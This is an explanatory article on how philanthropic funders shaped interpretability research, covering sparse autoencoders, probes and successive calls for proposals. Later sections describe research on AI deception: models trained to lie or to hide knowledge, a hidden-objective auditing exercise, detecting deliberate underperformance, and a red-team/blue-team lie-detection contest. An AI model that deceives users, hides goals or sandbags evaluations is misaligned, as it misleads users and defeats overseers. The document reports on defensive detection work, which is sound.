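# Philanthropic funding of interpretability research and its effects on the field's agenda

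## What interpretability research is and who funds it

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) models by examining their internal workings. AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have interpretability teams. Much of the money for university, nonprofit and independent researchers has come from a handful of private funders, most of whom hope the work will make advanced AI safer. These funders publish calls for proposals, make grants and pay for fellowships, which gives them some say in which research gets done. It is hard to establish how far their money has changed the field's direction.

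### Looking inside a network

A neural network performs a long series of arithmetic operations on numbers that describe an input, such as an image or a text. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds them up and passes on the result, called its activation. Developers design the training process that sets the weights, but they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

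For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, detects wheels, and a neuron in a later layer detects cars. The weights between them are positive at the bottom of the car detector's window on the image and not elsewhere. In *Interpretability*, Olah (2021) attributed this to cars having wheels at the bottom. This modest finding explains particular weights inside the network. Testing whether InceptionV1 labels cars correctly would not explain them. The finding also implies that a wheel near the top of the window should not increase the car detector's activation, which a researcher can check by editing the picture. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that the effects of changing a weight are often hard to predict even where researchers understand the mechanism.

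Researchers call "wheel" and "car" features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents internally. The two detectors and the weights that join them form a circuit. In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, researchers try to reverse engineer networks in this way into algorithms that people can understand. In 2021 Olah estimated that researchers had worked out about 30 percent of InceptionV1's neurons, far more than for any other model. The largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered by then had about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a language model.

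Size is one obstacle, and another is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah imagined an auditor who finds a "female" neuron that excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, and who would probably conclude that the model is biased. If instead a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, it is much less clear what to conclude. One theory, called superposition, is that the network has more features to store than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a direction across many neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles but many more at nearly right angles, so the features overlap slightly and stay mostly separable.

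Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to separate the overlapping features. An SAE is a small second network trained to approximate a model's activations *x* as a weighted sum of learned directions, *x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, with a penalty that keeps nearly all the weights *f* at zero for any one input. Researchers then read the inputs that activate a direction and hypothesize which feature it represents. Training rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction, which does not guarantee that the model itself uses those directions. Sharkey and colleagues list the weak theoretical foundations of current decomposition methods among the field's open problems.

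A probe can find only a concept that the researcher chose in advance. To build a probe for falsehood, a researcher runs true and false statements through the model, records the activations and trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. One small model that had learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) used a Fourier transform, which nobody would have thought to look for and which researchers understood only in retrospect. A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies the concept. Steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, gives a partial check, because altering the activations along a direction that the model really uses should change what it does.

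Probes, SAEs and steering are white-box methods, meaning they need access to the model's internals. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. A black-box baseline is the best result obtainable without looking inside the model, and it is the natural standard for judging a white-box method. If a second model can detect lies from the transcript as reliably as a probe can from the activations, the probe has added little. Schmidt Sciences, one of the funders described below, included this comparison in its 2026 call for proposals, *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*.

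Funders have helped describe the field as well as pay for it. Olah wrote his account for Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, assembled the review by Sharkey and colleagues on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

### The main philanthropic funders

Open Philanthropy is the largest of them. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and it changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion across all causes. Other donors supplied a little over $200 million of the more than $1 billion given in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Salaried grantmakers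 make the decisions. By September 2026 a typical grant needed the approval of one person besides the grantmaker who had investigated it, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The staff usually seek out grantees themselves, and their grants run from $12,000 to $160 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Some staff come from the field they fund, including Jake Mendel, a programme officer for technical AI safety who was a research scientist at Apollo Research, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

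Schmidt Sciences is a science foundation created and funded by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. It considers proposals only in response to its own calls, which programme staff run with an advisory board. The head of its AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and Schmidt Sciences' website had not listed a successor by November. It funds defined projects by academics and nonprofits. Its 2026 interpretability call, which concentrated on deceptive behaviour by language models, offered between $300,000 and $1 million over one to three years, according to Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026). The call closed in May, and Schmidt Sciences had not announced any awards by the start of November.

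The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has mainly distributed money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In its S-Process, part-time evaluators assess applications, and Tallinn decides how much to defer to each evaluator. In 2025, twelve evaluators took part and the fund recommended $34.33 million (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Most of these grants were general support, which organizations may spend as they choose. Interpretability is a small part of the list, which also includes AI policy groups, journalism and biosecurity. In 2026, Moskovitz joined as a second funder and provided $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that the fund recommended in its main round, so SFF and Coefficient Giving now draw partly on the same fortune.

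The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was much smaller. It pooled donations under the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, and from 2017 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Grants averaged about $43,000 and often went to an individual or a project with no other backer. The fund's managers were mostly researchers, policy specialists and heads of organizations who spent less than half their time on grantmaking. They closed the fund in August 2026. One manager explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that grants to individuals, to companies and for policy-related work had caused the Centre disproportionate legal and administrative trouble. Over time, the manager had begun to adjust which grants the fund would consider to suit what the Centre could handle.

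Manifund, an online platform that Austin Chen founded in 2023, gives chosen individuals budgets to make grants on their own, a practice known as regranting. Donors can back a particular regrantor. The programme's 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. One of them is Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, whose grants show that a funder's job title may not reveal their agenda. In the year from April 2025, Nanda gave about $20,000 towards two interpretability software libraries, TransformerLens and SAELens, and their developers. His largest grant, $200,000, went to Forethought, a group that studies how society might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI.

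### Companies, governments and investors

Philanthropic funders pay for work without expecting ownership or profit in return. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. An unstated share of these sums is for interpretability.

A company's research budget works differently, because the employer chooses the problems, pays the salaries and supplies the computing power and models. Companies do not normally report interpretability spending separately from other research, so it can't be compared reliably with Coefficient Giving's. Their gifts to outsiders are more like philanthropy. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, announced a $5 million fund in September 2026, with interpretability among its listed interests.

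Governments also fund interpretability research. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation. The programme offers universities awards of about $1.5 million over one year for work on interpretability and three related areas. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, but not all of it is state money. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the amount each contributed is not public.

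Venture capital firms buy shares in companies and expect a return. They fund interpretability start-ups such as Goodfire, whose researcher Tom McGrath contributed to the review by Sharkey and colleagues. Some funders now both make grants and invest. Halcyon Futures, which helps to start AI safety organizations, offers nonprofits grants of up to $3 million and invests up to $5 million, sometimes much more, in companies. Coefficient Giving also invests in AI companies now. By default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies that would be affected by the AI policy work it funds.

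### What counts as an effect on the agenda

An agenda effect is a change that a source of money causes in the questions, methods or people a field pursues. For example, a funder's effect on the number of researchers working on sparse autoencoders is the actual number minus the number there would have been without the funder. Nobody can observe the second number, so every estimate uses a substitute, such as a similar group that got no grant or the trend before the money arrived.

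Funding can change a research group's questions, its methods or its members, and evidence of one change is not evidence of the others. Suppose a university group trains probes to study how models represent grammar. If a grant leads the group to use the same probes to study lying instead, its question has changed. If the group was already studying lying and takes up sparse autoencoders because funders prefer them, its method has changed. A fellowship that brings a physicist into the group changes who does the work, but may leave the questions and methods as they were.

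A list of grants describes, at best, part of *Y*₁. A funder with good judgment will back methods that are already becoming popular, so its list will look just like that of a funder who made them popular. This problem is serious here because Coefficient Giving's staff look for promising grantees and Manifund's regrantors often support people whose work they know.

A list of grants also does not show who would have paid otherwise. The LTFF's managers recalled that few others made AI safety grants when the fund began in 2017, whereas several large programmes did so by 2026. A $50,000 grant might have been decisive in the first year and easy to replace in the last, but the database entries would be identical. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, whether AI safety infrastructure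 such as the nonprofit laboratory Redwood Research would exist without philanthropic funding, and Berger replied that it clearly would not. That is plausible, though Berger runs Redwood's funder. His claim is about philanthropy as a whole, so it leaves open whether another donor would have replaced Coefficient Giving, and what Redwood would then have studied.

When a grant is labeled general support, the label does not show what research the money funds. In 2025, SFF recommended $276,000 for Timaeus, a research group which had a contributor to the review by Sharkey and colleagues, and listed the purpose only as general support. Even a grant for a named project can free up an organization's other money for something else.

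The lists also have gaps. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organization called Resolution, was missing from its public database months after the announcement, and Manifund calculated that the LTFF's database lacks roughly 123 grants worth $4.9 million. Unsuccessful applicants, who would make the most useful comparison group, seldom appear. When grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, gave away $1 million in 2026, it funded 33 of 581 applications. At any fund, some rejected applicants will have reshaped a project to suit the funder, and if they continue with the new version, the funder has changed the agenda without making a grant.

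## How Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals defined the work

Open Philanthropy has twice told interpretability researchers in detail what it would pay for, in October 2021 and again in early 2025. Most of its grants come from the staff's own searches rather than from such calls, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. It planned to spend roughly $40 million through the 2025 call, while its technical AI safety team granted more than $150 million that year, according to MATS, a fellowship programme that places junior grantmakers with the team. But the calls were public, so even researchers who never applied could read what the funder wanted and why. The team intended to shape the field. Its head wrote in *New roles on my team*, a recruitment post, that it aimed to "build thriving fields in high priority research areas" by making grants.

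### The 2021 call

Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal ran Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers intend. Interpretability was one of four directions, along with measuring risks, improving the human feedback that developers use in training, and making models truthful. Olah, who by then worked at Anthropic, wrote the interpretability section. His main example of good research was Circuits, a series of articles on image networks that he had led. He knew better than almost anyone what was feasible, but the arrangement also meant that the leading advocate of one approach described the research Open Philanthropy would fund.

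Olah first distinguished known from unknown safety problems. Developers can test for problems they expect and try to train them away, but they can't test for problems nobody has thought of, and a model might behave well throughout training and badly afterwards. Software engineers find unexpected problems partly by reading the code, and Olah wanted auditors to be able to do something similar with neural networks. As evidence that this might work, he cited CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers had found neurons in it for religion, disability, pregnancy and other personal characteristics, whereas studies of bias mostly focused on a few categories such as race and gender. One neuron for Asian culture raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured".

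Olah set six requirements for proposals:

1. The research should translate a network's parameters into algorithms that people can understand.
2. A rigorous account of a narrow part of a model is preferable to a looser account of the whole.
3. Methods should be able to discover algorithms that nobody anticipated, without assuming beforehand what the network computes.
4. Methods should work on standard, widely used networks.
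5. Methods should have some plausible route to a full mechanistic understanding.
6. With enough human effort, methods should scale to complete understanding, so the work must not grow exponentially with the size of the model.

Probes fit these terms badly because they start from a concept the researcher picked and do not explain how the weights compute anything. Olah did not exclude probes or any other method by name, and he was open to ideas outside the Circuits approach, but a group that only trained probes would have struggled to write a convincing application. He listed some questions of particular interest for safety, such as whether a language model is deliberately deceiving its users, but general progress in reverse engineering was enough. He did not ask applicants to show that an explanation was useful, or that it revealed more than testing the model from outside would.

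The long-term goal was to understand one modern network completely. Olah suggested several ways to demonstrate such understanding. Researchers might assume their theory of every neuron in one layer is right, show that the weights then produce the features they expect in the next layer, and repeat this through the network. Or they might create a working copy of the network by writing all the weights by hand, without consulting the original. Researchers had roughly met these standards for InceptionV1's curve detectors, which respond to curved edges, but nobody had met them for a whole network of any complexity.

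Olah divided the work into three directions. One was to find more features and circuits, which he recommended to newcomers because they could be fairly sure of finding something. Another was to scale the approach up by looking for regularities that reduce the work. In the early layers of an image network, for example, many neurons are rotated or resized versions of one another, so explaining one largely explains the rest. This can simplify a circuit as much as 50-fold. Olah hoped to find similar shortcuts in language models, or a way to isolate the small part of a model that matters for a safety question.

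The remaining direction was to deal with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Olah asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network into a larger one whose neurons each have a single meaning. SAEs later attempted something very close to this. Open Philanthropy's call included the idea before SAEs became popular, although Olah's employer could pursue it without a grant.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* allowed applicants to request up to $1 million over at most two years. Anyone could apply, including company employees and people with no institutional affiliation. Open Philanthropy would not renew the grants, though it might invite the best grantees to seek larger ones. Applicants had to submit a proposal of two to five pages describing the work, the result they hoped for, and how that result would help prevent AI systems from taking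 power away from humanity. Beckstead and Bergal expected the last part to be short but promised to examine it critically. A researcher interested in circuits for purely scientific reasons would still have had to argue that the work would help reduce this risk.

### Christiano's case for smaller studies

Paul Christiano, who had recently founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, replied within days in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (Christiano, 2021). He agreed with nearly all of Olah's section but leaned further towards detailed study of tiny parts of a network. He thought researchers almost never understood any part well, so it was too early to worry about whether their methods would scale. He expected that once they could explain small pieces properly, they could automate the steps at an affordable cost. He would reconsider if they completed many small studies and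 the work got no easier.

Open Philanthropy had expressed particular interest in proposals for scaling mechanistic interpretability to larger models, but Christiano worried about projects doing this too soon. He argued that as models grow, their most interpretable parts become easier to understand and their least interpretable parts become harder, so researchers could report progress while avoiding the parts that matter. He added that he had almost no first-hand experience of the work and that Olah had a great deal.

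Christiano also suggested testing whether researchers understood a piece of the network by replacing it with a handwritten algorithm and checking that the network performed as well as before. The Circuits researchers had tried this with the curve detectors. Setting those neurons' activations to zero reduced accuracy by 3.3%, and the handwritten substitute recovered half of the loss. Christiano thought this was the right kind of experiment but considered the result preliminary, because the sample was small and switching neurons off might be so damaging that even a crude approximation would recover half the loss. He suggested that a newcomer "finish the job" on curve detectors before moving to another neuron of similar complexity.

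He was less sure than Olah that neurons with several meanings were something to avoid. A transistor in a computer takes part in many unrelated calculations, so it makes little sense to ask what it represents. Neurons in a powerful AI system might be similar. Researchers could still try to write an algorithm they understood that performed as well as the network, even if no single neuron could be explained simply.

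Christiano's test is stricter than any of the six requirements, but like them, it measures how well researchers understand a mechanism. A group could pass it without finding a use for the explanation. Open Philanthropy took up the question of usefulness in 2025.

### Who received the money in 2022

In April 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $14,459,002 in awards across the four directions and named 24 recipients (*Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, 2022). Six were in the interpretability group. David Bau of Northeastern University, Eugene Belilovsky of Concordia University, Ruth Fong of Princeton and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto had university posts. The other two, Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, were listed without an institution. Bau's group later received further support.

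The announcement did not include the size of each grant or the number of applicants. If all 24 recipients had received the same amount, interpretability's share would have been about $3.6 million. The true figure could be quite different, since a grant to one person without a laboratory is usually smaller than one to a professor who employs students.

By March 2024, when Open Philanthropy updated the list, the total had risen to $15,700,072 and Surya Ganguli of Stanford had joined the interpretability group. The list no longer included MacDiarmid, Wang, or the two recipients in other groups who had no institution. Open Philanthropy gave no reason, and the change may be only record-keeping. By May 2025 the total was $16,604,737 and the interpretability group included Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep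 Learning Systems* (2022). The 2022 and 2025 lists both have six interpretability names, but the later one contains only university researchers, so anyone using it to work out whom the call had reached would miss the independent researchers.

Belinkov's grant suggests that Open Philanthropy did not restrict the money to people who worked in the Circuits style. When Open Philanthropy's staff wrote about probes in 2025, they referred readers to Belinkov's work. The list does not describe the projects, however, so the grant may have been for something other than probes.

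### Who wrote the 2025 call, and for whom

Open Philanthropy's staff drew up the 2025 list of research areas in consultation with technical advisers. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) announced plans to spend about $40 million on the 21 areas over five months. The staff acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas their grant evaluators knew and was not meant as an objective ranking. MATS told prospective fellows, who may draft sections of future calls, that writing one usually takes a long literature review and conversations with many outsiders. MATS lists two programme officers on the team, Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau, both of whom have done interpretability research. The call cites Mendel's work in its references on the geometry of features and on toy models.

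Starting an application was easier than in 2021. Researchers sent a 300-word expression of interest, and staff invited promising applicants to submit more. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for access to commercial models, a single project, a new professor's laboratory or a whole new organization. Staff also influenced some projects before paying for any of the work, by telling applicants to revise their ideas and resubmit. Open Philanthropy kept the form open for these applicants until July, three months after the deadline.

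The call also favoured people who already knew the literature. In its answers to applicants' questions, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* listed common reasons for failure, including poor knowledge of earlier research and no evidence of experience with machine-learning projects. It advised applicants to read some or all of the papers linked in the relevant section. Open Philanthropy (2025) posted the full guide on a research forum and said it had links to hundreds of papers and blog posts and about a hundred example projects, so even people who never applied could use it as a reading list.

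Interpretability accounted for a large share of the 21 areas in the call, but most of its areas were not among those the staff most wanted to fund. Staff put a star beside their favourite areas and a dagger beside those where they would hold proposals to a high standard. Seven areas came under "model transparency", and only one of them had a star, compared with four of the five areas on adversarial testing. Another interpretability area, on using a model's internals to estimate how often it will misbehave, had a star but belonged to a different group.

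One commenter on the forum regretted that most of the research areas concerned evaluation or basic science and few concerned how to build a system that does what its developer intends. The commenter conceded that such work often needs near-frontier models and a lot of computing power, so it suits companies better than universities.

### What the 2025 call asked of interpretability

The starred transparency area was applications of white-box techniques. In Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, the detailed guide to the areas, staff argued that partial understanding can reduce risk even though researchers are far from rigorously explaining everything important inside a network. They wanted researchers to try white-box methods on practical tasks such as steering a model, finding inputs that make it misbehave, removing dangerous knowledge and detecting when it deliberately underperforms in a test.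 They expected current techniques to fail at many of these tasks and would also fund research into why.

Applicants in this area had to compare the strongest white-box and black-box methods available. For example, a group that steers a model to make it more truthful should also try better prompts and fine-tuning (further training on suitable examples). Open Philanthropy was interested in projects that fixed the data and model access researchers could use, since a white-box method could otherwise do better merely because it had more data or access. Staff pointed to an experiment by Durmus and colleagues in which steering with SAE features reduced bias no better than prompting did. Staff also noted that combining white-box and black-box methods might work better than using either alone.

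Similar rules applied to activation monitoring, which uses probes to catch bad behaviour while a model is running. Researchers with plenty of labelled examples should compare the probe with the model itself fine-tuned as a classifier, while those with few might use a prompted model as the baseline. Staff preferred probes that detect something about a model's output, such as a false statement it is about to make, over probes that classify the text it is reading. They knew of no case in which probes had yet proved useful for realistic oversight.

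Applicants in the area on finding features had to identify which limitation of SAEs and related methods they meant to address, but they did not have to include black-box baselines. Staff called these methods a significant breakthrough but wanted research that tested the assumptions behind them. One assumption is that a model represents each feature as a direction, but a model might arrange the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction would capture. Another is that features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Information about a word's position in the text is present for every word, so an SAE that lets only a few features be active at once may represent it poorly. The sparsity penalty also seems to encourage very specific features where a more general one would be more informative.

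A deeper objection is that researchers may never find the true features by studying the activations in one part of a model at a time. Staff suggested trying to decompose the weights directly. They also warned about flexible probes, which can learn a concept from the training examples even if the model does not represent it. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on randomly shuffled labels or on activations from a randomized model. If the probe does almost as well in either case, its accuracy is weak evidence about what the original model represents.

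In the same area, Open Philanthropy's staff warned against "hill-climbing", which meant making small changes to an existing technique to improve its score on an established metric. A thoughtful modification of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could still qualify, but other things being equal, they were more likely to fund a substantially different technique, because they didn't want too many researchers working on a small part of the problem. This preference was in slight tension with their request for more interpretability benchmarks, since a popular benchmark gives researchers a new score to improve. They partly anticipated the problem by asking for benchmarks that did not build in the assumptions of the most popular methods. One approach is to train networks that implement a known algorithm and see whether researchers can recover it.

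Olah's goal of understanding a whole network remained in the research area on toy models, which are small networks that share some feature of large ones. Staff wanted researchers to reverse engineer a wider variety of them. The best-known success, reverse engineering a network that had learned modular addition, had inspired a lot of further research, and staff thought it reasonable to worry that the field was fitting its ideas too closely to that one case. Christiano would probably have approved of working with such small models, though staff preferred ones with some connection to language models.

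More transparent architectures, the transparency area marked with a dagger, involved designing new models that are easier to understand than current ones. Applicants had to aim for a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small public model, and to check that it was more interpretable. Staff wrote that the topic had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and that they might not have the expertise to pick out useful proposals. A good idea could therefore go unfunded because staff did not recognize its merit.

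The starred area outside the transparency group covers estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to find by random sampling. Wu and Hilton had tested methods that extrapolate from a model's activations against importance sampling, a black-box technique that deliberately draws more of the inputs likely to cause the behaviour, and importance sampling did better. Open Philanthropy still backed the white-box activation methods, which staff preferred because they might continue to work when the behaviour is too rare for any sampling technique to find. Importance sampling was therefore a baseline for measuring progress, and losing to it did not disqualify an approach.

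### The 2025 awards and a later call

The 2025 awards are harder to trace than those from 2022. Redwood Research received $1.1 million for collaborations with outside researchers on projects related to the call, according to Good Ventures. Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, won two grants under the same call, according to a university notice that Granted AI reproduced. Neither description identifies the work as interpretability. Open Philanthropy also gave Stanford University $743,500 for interpretability research led by Christopher Potts, but Good Ventures' entry does not connect that gift to the call. It is unclear how much of the planned $40 million went to interpretability, or whether the starred area received more than the others.

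In September 2026 the funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organizations and other ambitious initiatives. Its *About Project Tailwind* describes talent as the main bottleneck. The funder offers a bounty for successful founder referrals and holds pitch days with partner organizations. Interpretability researchers could apply, but they would need to propose an institution or something similarly ambitious, whereas the 2021 and 2025 calls had invited individual research projects.

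### Correcting the first call or following the field

| | 2021 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reverse engineer networks into readable algorithms, so that auditors can find problems nobody anticipated | Put partial understanding to practical use, and find better ways to identify features |
| Preferred method | Circuits: explaining features and the weights between them | No single method; interest in probes, steering, toy models and alternatives to SAEs |
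| Test of success | A rigorous explanation of the parameters, ideally good enough to rebuild the network by hand | For applications, a comparison with the best black-box method; for monitoring, a comparison with strong baselines |
| Exclusions | Methods that assume in advance what the network computes, or that have no route to full understanding | Applications without black-box baselines; a high bar for transparent architectures and lower priority for small changes to existing techniques |

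The two calls differ most in how they treat partial understanding. In 2021, Olah required methods to have a route to a complete explanation. In 2025, Open Philanthropy said it would fund a spectrum of research that began with "useful kludges". Olah had also listed transparent architectures, models that are easier to interpret, among the other subjects on which he would welcome proposals, but the 2025 staff advised applicants who had a choice to pick something else.

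Olah had asked for methods that do not presuppose what a network computes. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's staff applied this principle to a later method, sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs are based on the assumption that features are sparse and correspond to directions, and the staff wanted researchers to find out whether that was true.

The 2025 call seems to have followed changes already under way in the field. By then SAEs were the most widely studied way to find features, and researchers had already published the criticisms of them and the unfavourable comparisons with black-box methods that the staff cited. The staff justified their priorities with this literature rather than with a review of what the 2021 grants had achieved. The case for calling the 2025 call a correction is strongest for transparent architectures, where the staff did cite a history of disappointing work, though they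 did not mention their own earlier invitation.

The call followed the literature but was not neutral. Researchers disagreed about how much to expect from SAEs, and the staff took a side by favouring substantially different techniques. They also made black-box comparisons, already a good research habit, a condition for funding in their favourite interpretability area. This gave groups with no interest in such comparisons a financial reason to make them.

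## How Schmidt Sciences tied its money to detecting deception

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call covered 21 research areas, while Schmidt Sciences narrowed its focus to deception. A broad survey of mechanistic interpretability was published on Schmidt Sciences' behalf in January 2025. Fourteen months later, the organization invited proposals for tools that detect when language models deceive people and stop them from doing so.

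### The commissioned review

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the survey Apollo Research compiled, had 29 authors, six of whom worked at Apollo. The others included the Manifund regrantor Neel Nanda and David Bau, who had won a grant under Open Philanthropy's 2021 call.

Sharkey and colleagues discussed problems in the field's methods, then applications, and finally social questions such as how technical progress might help regulators. Most of the part on methods follows the steps of reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into components, form hypotheses about what each one does, and test them. The paper also covers probes and other methods that start from a chosen concept.

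The paper named five goals for the field: monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying a model's internal mechanisms, predicting its behaviour in new situations, improving how models are trained and run, and extracting knowledge that models have and people lack. It did not rank the problems. Detecting deception would belong under monitoring, but no heading in the table of contents mentions it. According to the paper, researchers also needed both better methods and more applications of the existing ones.

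Schmidt Sciences evidently wanted an overview of the field, but its sponsorship is weak evidence about what it wanted the overview to conclude. The authors described the review as a synthesis of their own views, and a funder seeking support for a deception programme would probably have asked for more about deception. The choice of Apollo may have had more influence, since whoever compiles a review can affect how it divides the subject. Apollo's staff were interested in deception, and three of the review's authors published a paper in 2025 on detecting it with probes.

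### A contest with hidden lies

Schmidt Sciences also planned a contest in which red teams would produce deceptive behaviour and blue teams would try to detect it. According to the programme's web page, *AI Interpretability*, blue teams would have to find behaviour they did not know about in advance.

This blinding matters because it is much easier to find something inside a model after learning what it is. For example, researchers have trained a model to work out a user's gender and deny knowing it. Someone who knows the secret can train a probe for gender, but an auditor who doesn't would have no reason to try that probe rather than thousands of others. Researchers working on a familiar dataset can also test many detectors and report the one that did best. Anthropic had earlier run a similar exercise in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and four other teams investigated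 it.

The contest, called Aletheia's Quest, took place in the summer of 2026. Cadenza Labs, a research group that studies lie detection, ran it with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service at Northeastern University that lets researchers inspect large models remotely. Schmidt Sciences paid for it, with support from Amazon Web Services. Peter Hase, a fellow at Schmidt Sciences, was one of the organizers, according to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest*.

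The organizers wanted to know how much more tools with access to a model's internals can do than black-box tools. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, a call published in March, offered each red team a $10,000 stipend to create a dataset of lies, and another $15,000 if the dataset met an agreed specification. Nine teams made datasets, so these payments could have totaled $225,000. The prize pool for the detectors was $50,000.

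The blinding was only partial. Blue teams knew they were looking for lies, which the organizers defined as statements a model believes to be false. They could also check their progress on two validation datasets as often as every 30 minutes, but they could not see the ten test datasets that decided the result.

The final ranking used AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that led for most of the month, reached 0.926 on the validation data with black-box methods and 0.945 with white-box methods. On the last day the team SAIN overtook it with about 0.95 and 0.97. Both teams' white-box scores were only about 0.02 higher than their black-box scores.

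EleutherAI's black-box detector was a small language model acting as a judge. It answered the user's question itself, broke the suspect model's reply into separate claims, and decided whether the reply was deceptive. For the white-box track, EleutherAI added the suspect model's verdict on its own transcript and a single probe used only in certain cases. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that the entry that won the white-box track on the test datasets also relied on the suspect model's judgment of its own transcript. Getting that judgment requires access to the suspect model but little understanding of how it works.

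Al Zami and colleagues also gave a good example of why blinding matters. They had built a lie detector from two directions in a model's activations. On Liars' Bench, a public collection of model-generated lies, it averaged 0.906 for one model, compared with 0.778 for a standard probe. They then froze their procedure and ran both detectors on eight of the contest's test datasets. Their detector averaged 0.657 and would have come 16th of 30, while the standard probe averaged 0.784 and would have come 5th. They had designed part of their detector after seeing earlier methods fail on Liars' Bench, which gave it an advantage there. The contest also used different models, which may account for some of the drop.

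The contest did not settle how much white-box access helps. EleutherAI complained that one of the two validation datasets was trivial, since the organizers' black-box baseline scored 0.961 on it. Many of the lies were about facts that another model could check. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI paired 120 trivia questions with the same reply, in which the suspect model said it did not know the answer. The suspect could actually answer half of the questions. Three judge models still scored between 0.66 and 0.76 at telling the false denials from the true ones, apparently because language models tend to be able to answer the same questions. A judge would lose this advantage if the suspect could answer many more questions than the judge could.

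EleutherAI tested five deception probes on a wide range of datasets, and every probe gave honest statements higher deception scores than lies on at least one dataset.

### What the 2026 call required

Schmidt Sciences published its interpretability call in March 2026, while the contest organizers were still recruiting red teams. Applications closed on 26 May, a month before the blue teams started, so applicants could not learn from the results.

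Schmidt Sciences defined deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or as the best action. A model that gives a wrong answer because it has the facts wrong is therefore not deceptive. The contest's definition covered only false statements, but Schmidt Sciences also included flattery that overrides the truth, misplaced confidence, evasiveness, leaving out information the user needs, and tampering with evidence.

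The definition is hard to apply because proving a contradiction requires knowing what the model internally represents, which is what the detector is meant to find out. The contest organizers addressed this by asking the model the same question several times without any pressure to lie. This works fairly well for facts, but it limits the test to beliefs the model will reveal in some setting. If a detector could read a belief the model never reveals, researchers would have no agreed answer to check it against.

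In its call, Schmidt Sciences demanded above all that new tools outperform baselines with no access to the model's weights. Steering methods had to do better than prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. Open Philanthropy had required a similar comparison in one area of its 2025 call, whereas Schmidt Sciences made it a goal of the whole programme. Schmidt Sciences also invited studies showing where black-box fine-tuning consistently outperforms steering.

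Schmidt Sciences described supervised probing as currently the best way to detect deceptive behaviour, which was more optimistic than the evidence warranted. Al Zami and colleagues noted that the strongest method overall on Liars' Bench was a language model that read the transcript. This judge failed on lies about the tested model's own knowledge, where white-box methods could help most.

The call excluded interpretability research with no clear application to deception. For example, it excluded work on SAE objectives (the formulas that SAEs are trained to optimize) that does not measure the effect on monitoring or steering. Researchers could still use SAEs or invent new ones if they measured that effect. The same condition applied to work on forecasting how models generalize, general-purpose auditing and adversarial robustness.

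Schmidt Sciences also capped overhead, the share of a grant that pays for an institution's buildings and administration, at 10%. If the cap is a percentage of direct research costs, the largest grant on offer, $1 million, leaves at least $909,000 for research. At an overhead rate of 50%, it would leave $667,000. A university that normally charges that rate has to cover the difference from other funds or turn the grant down.

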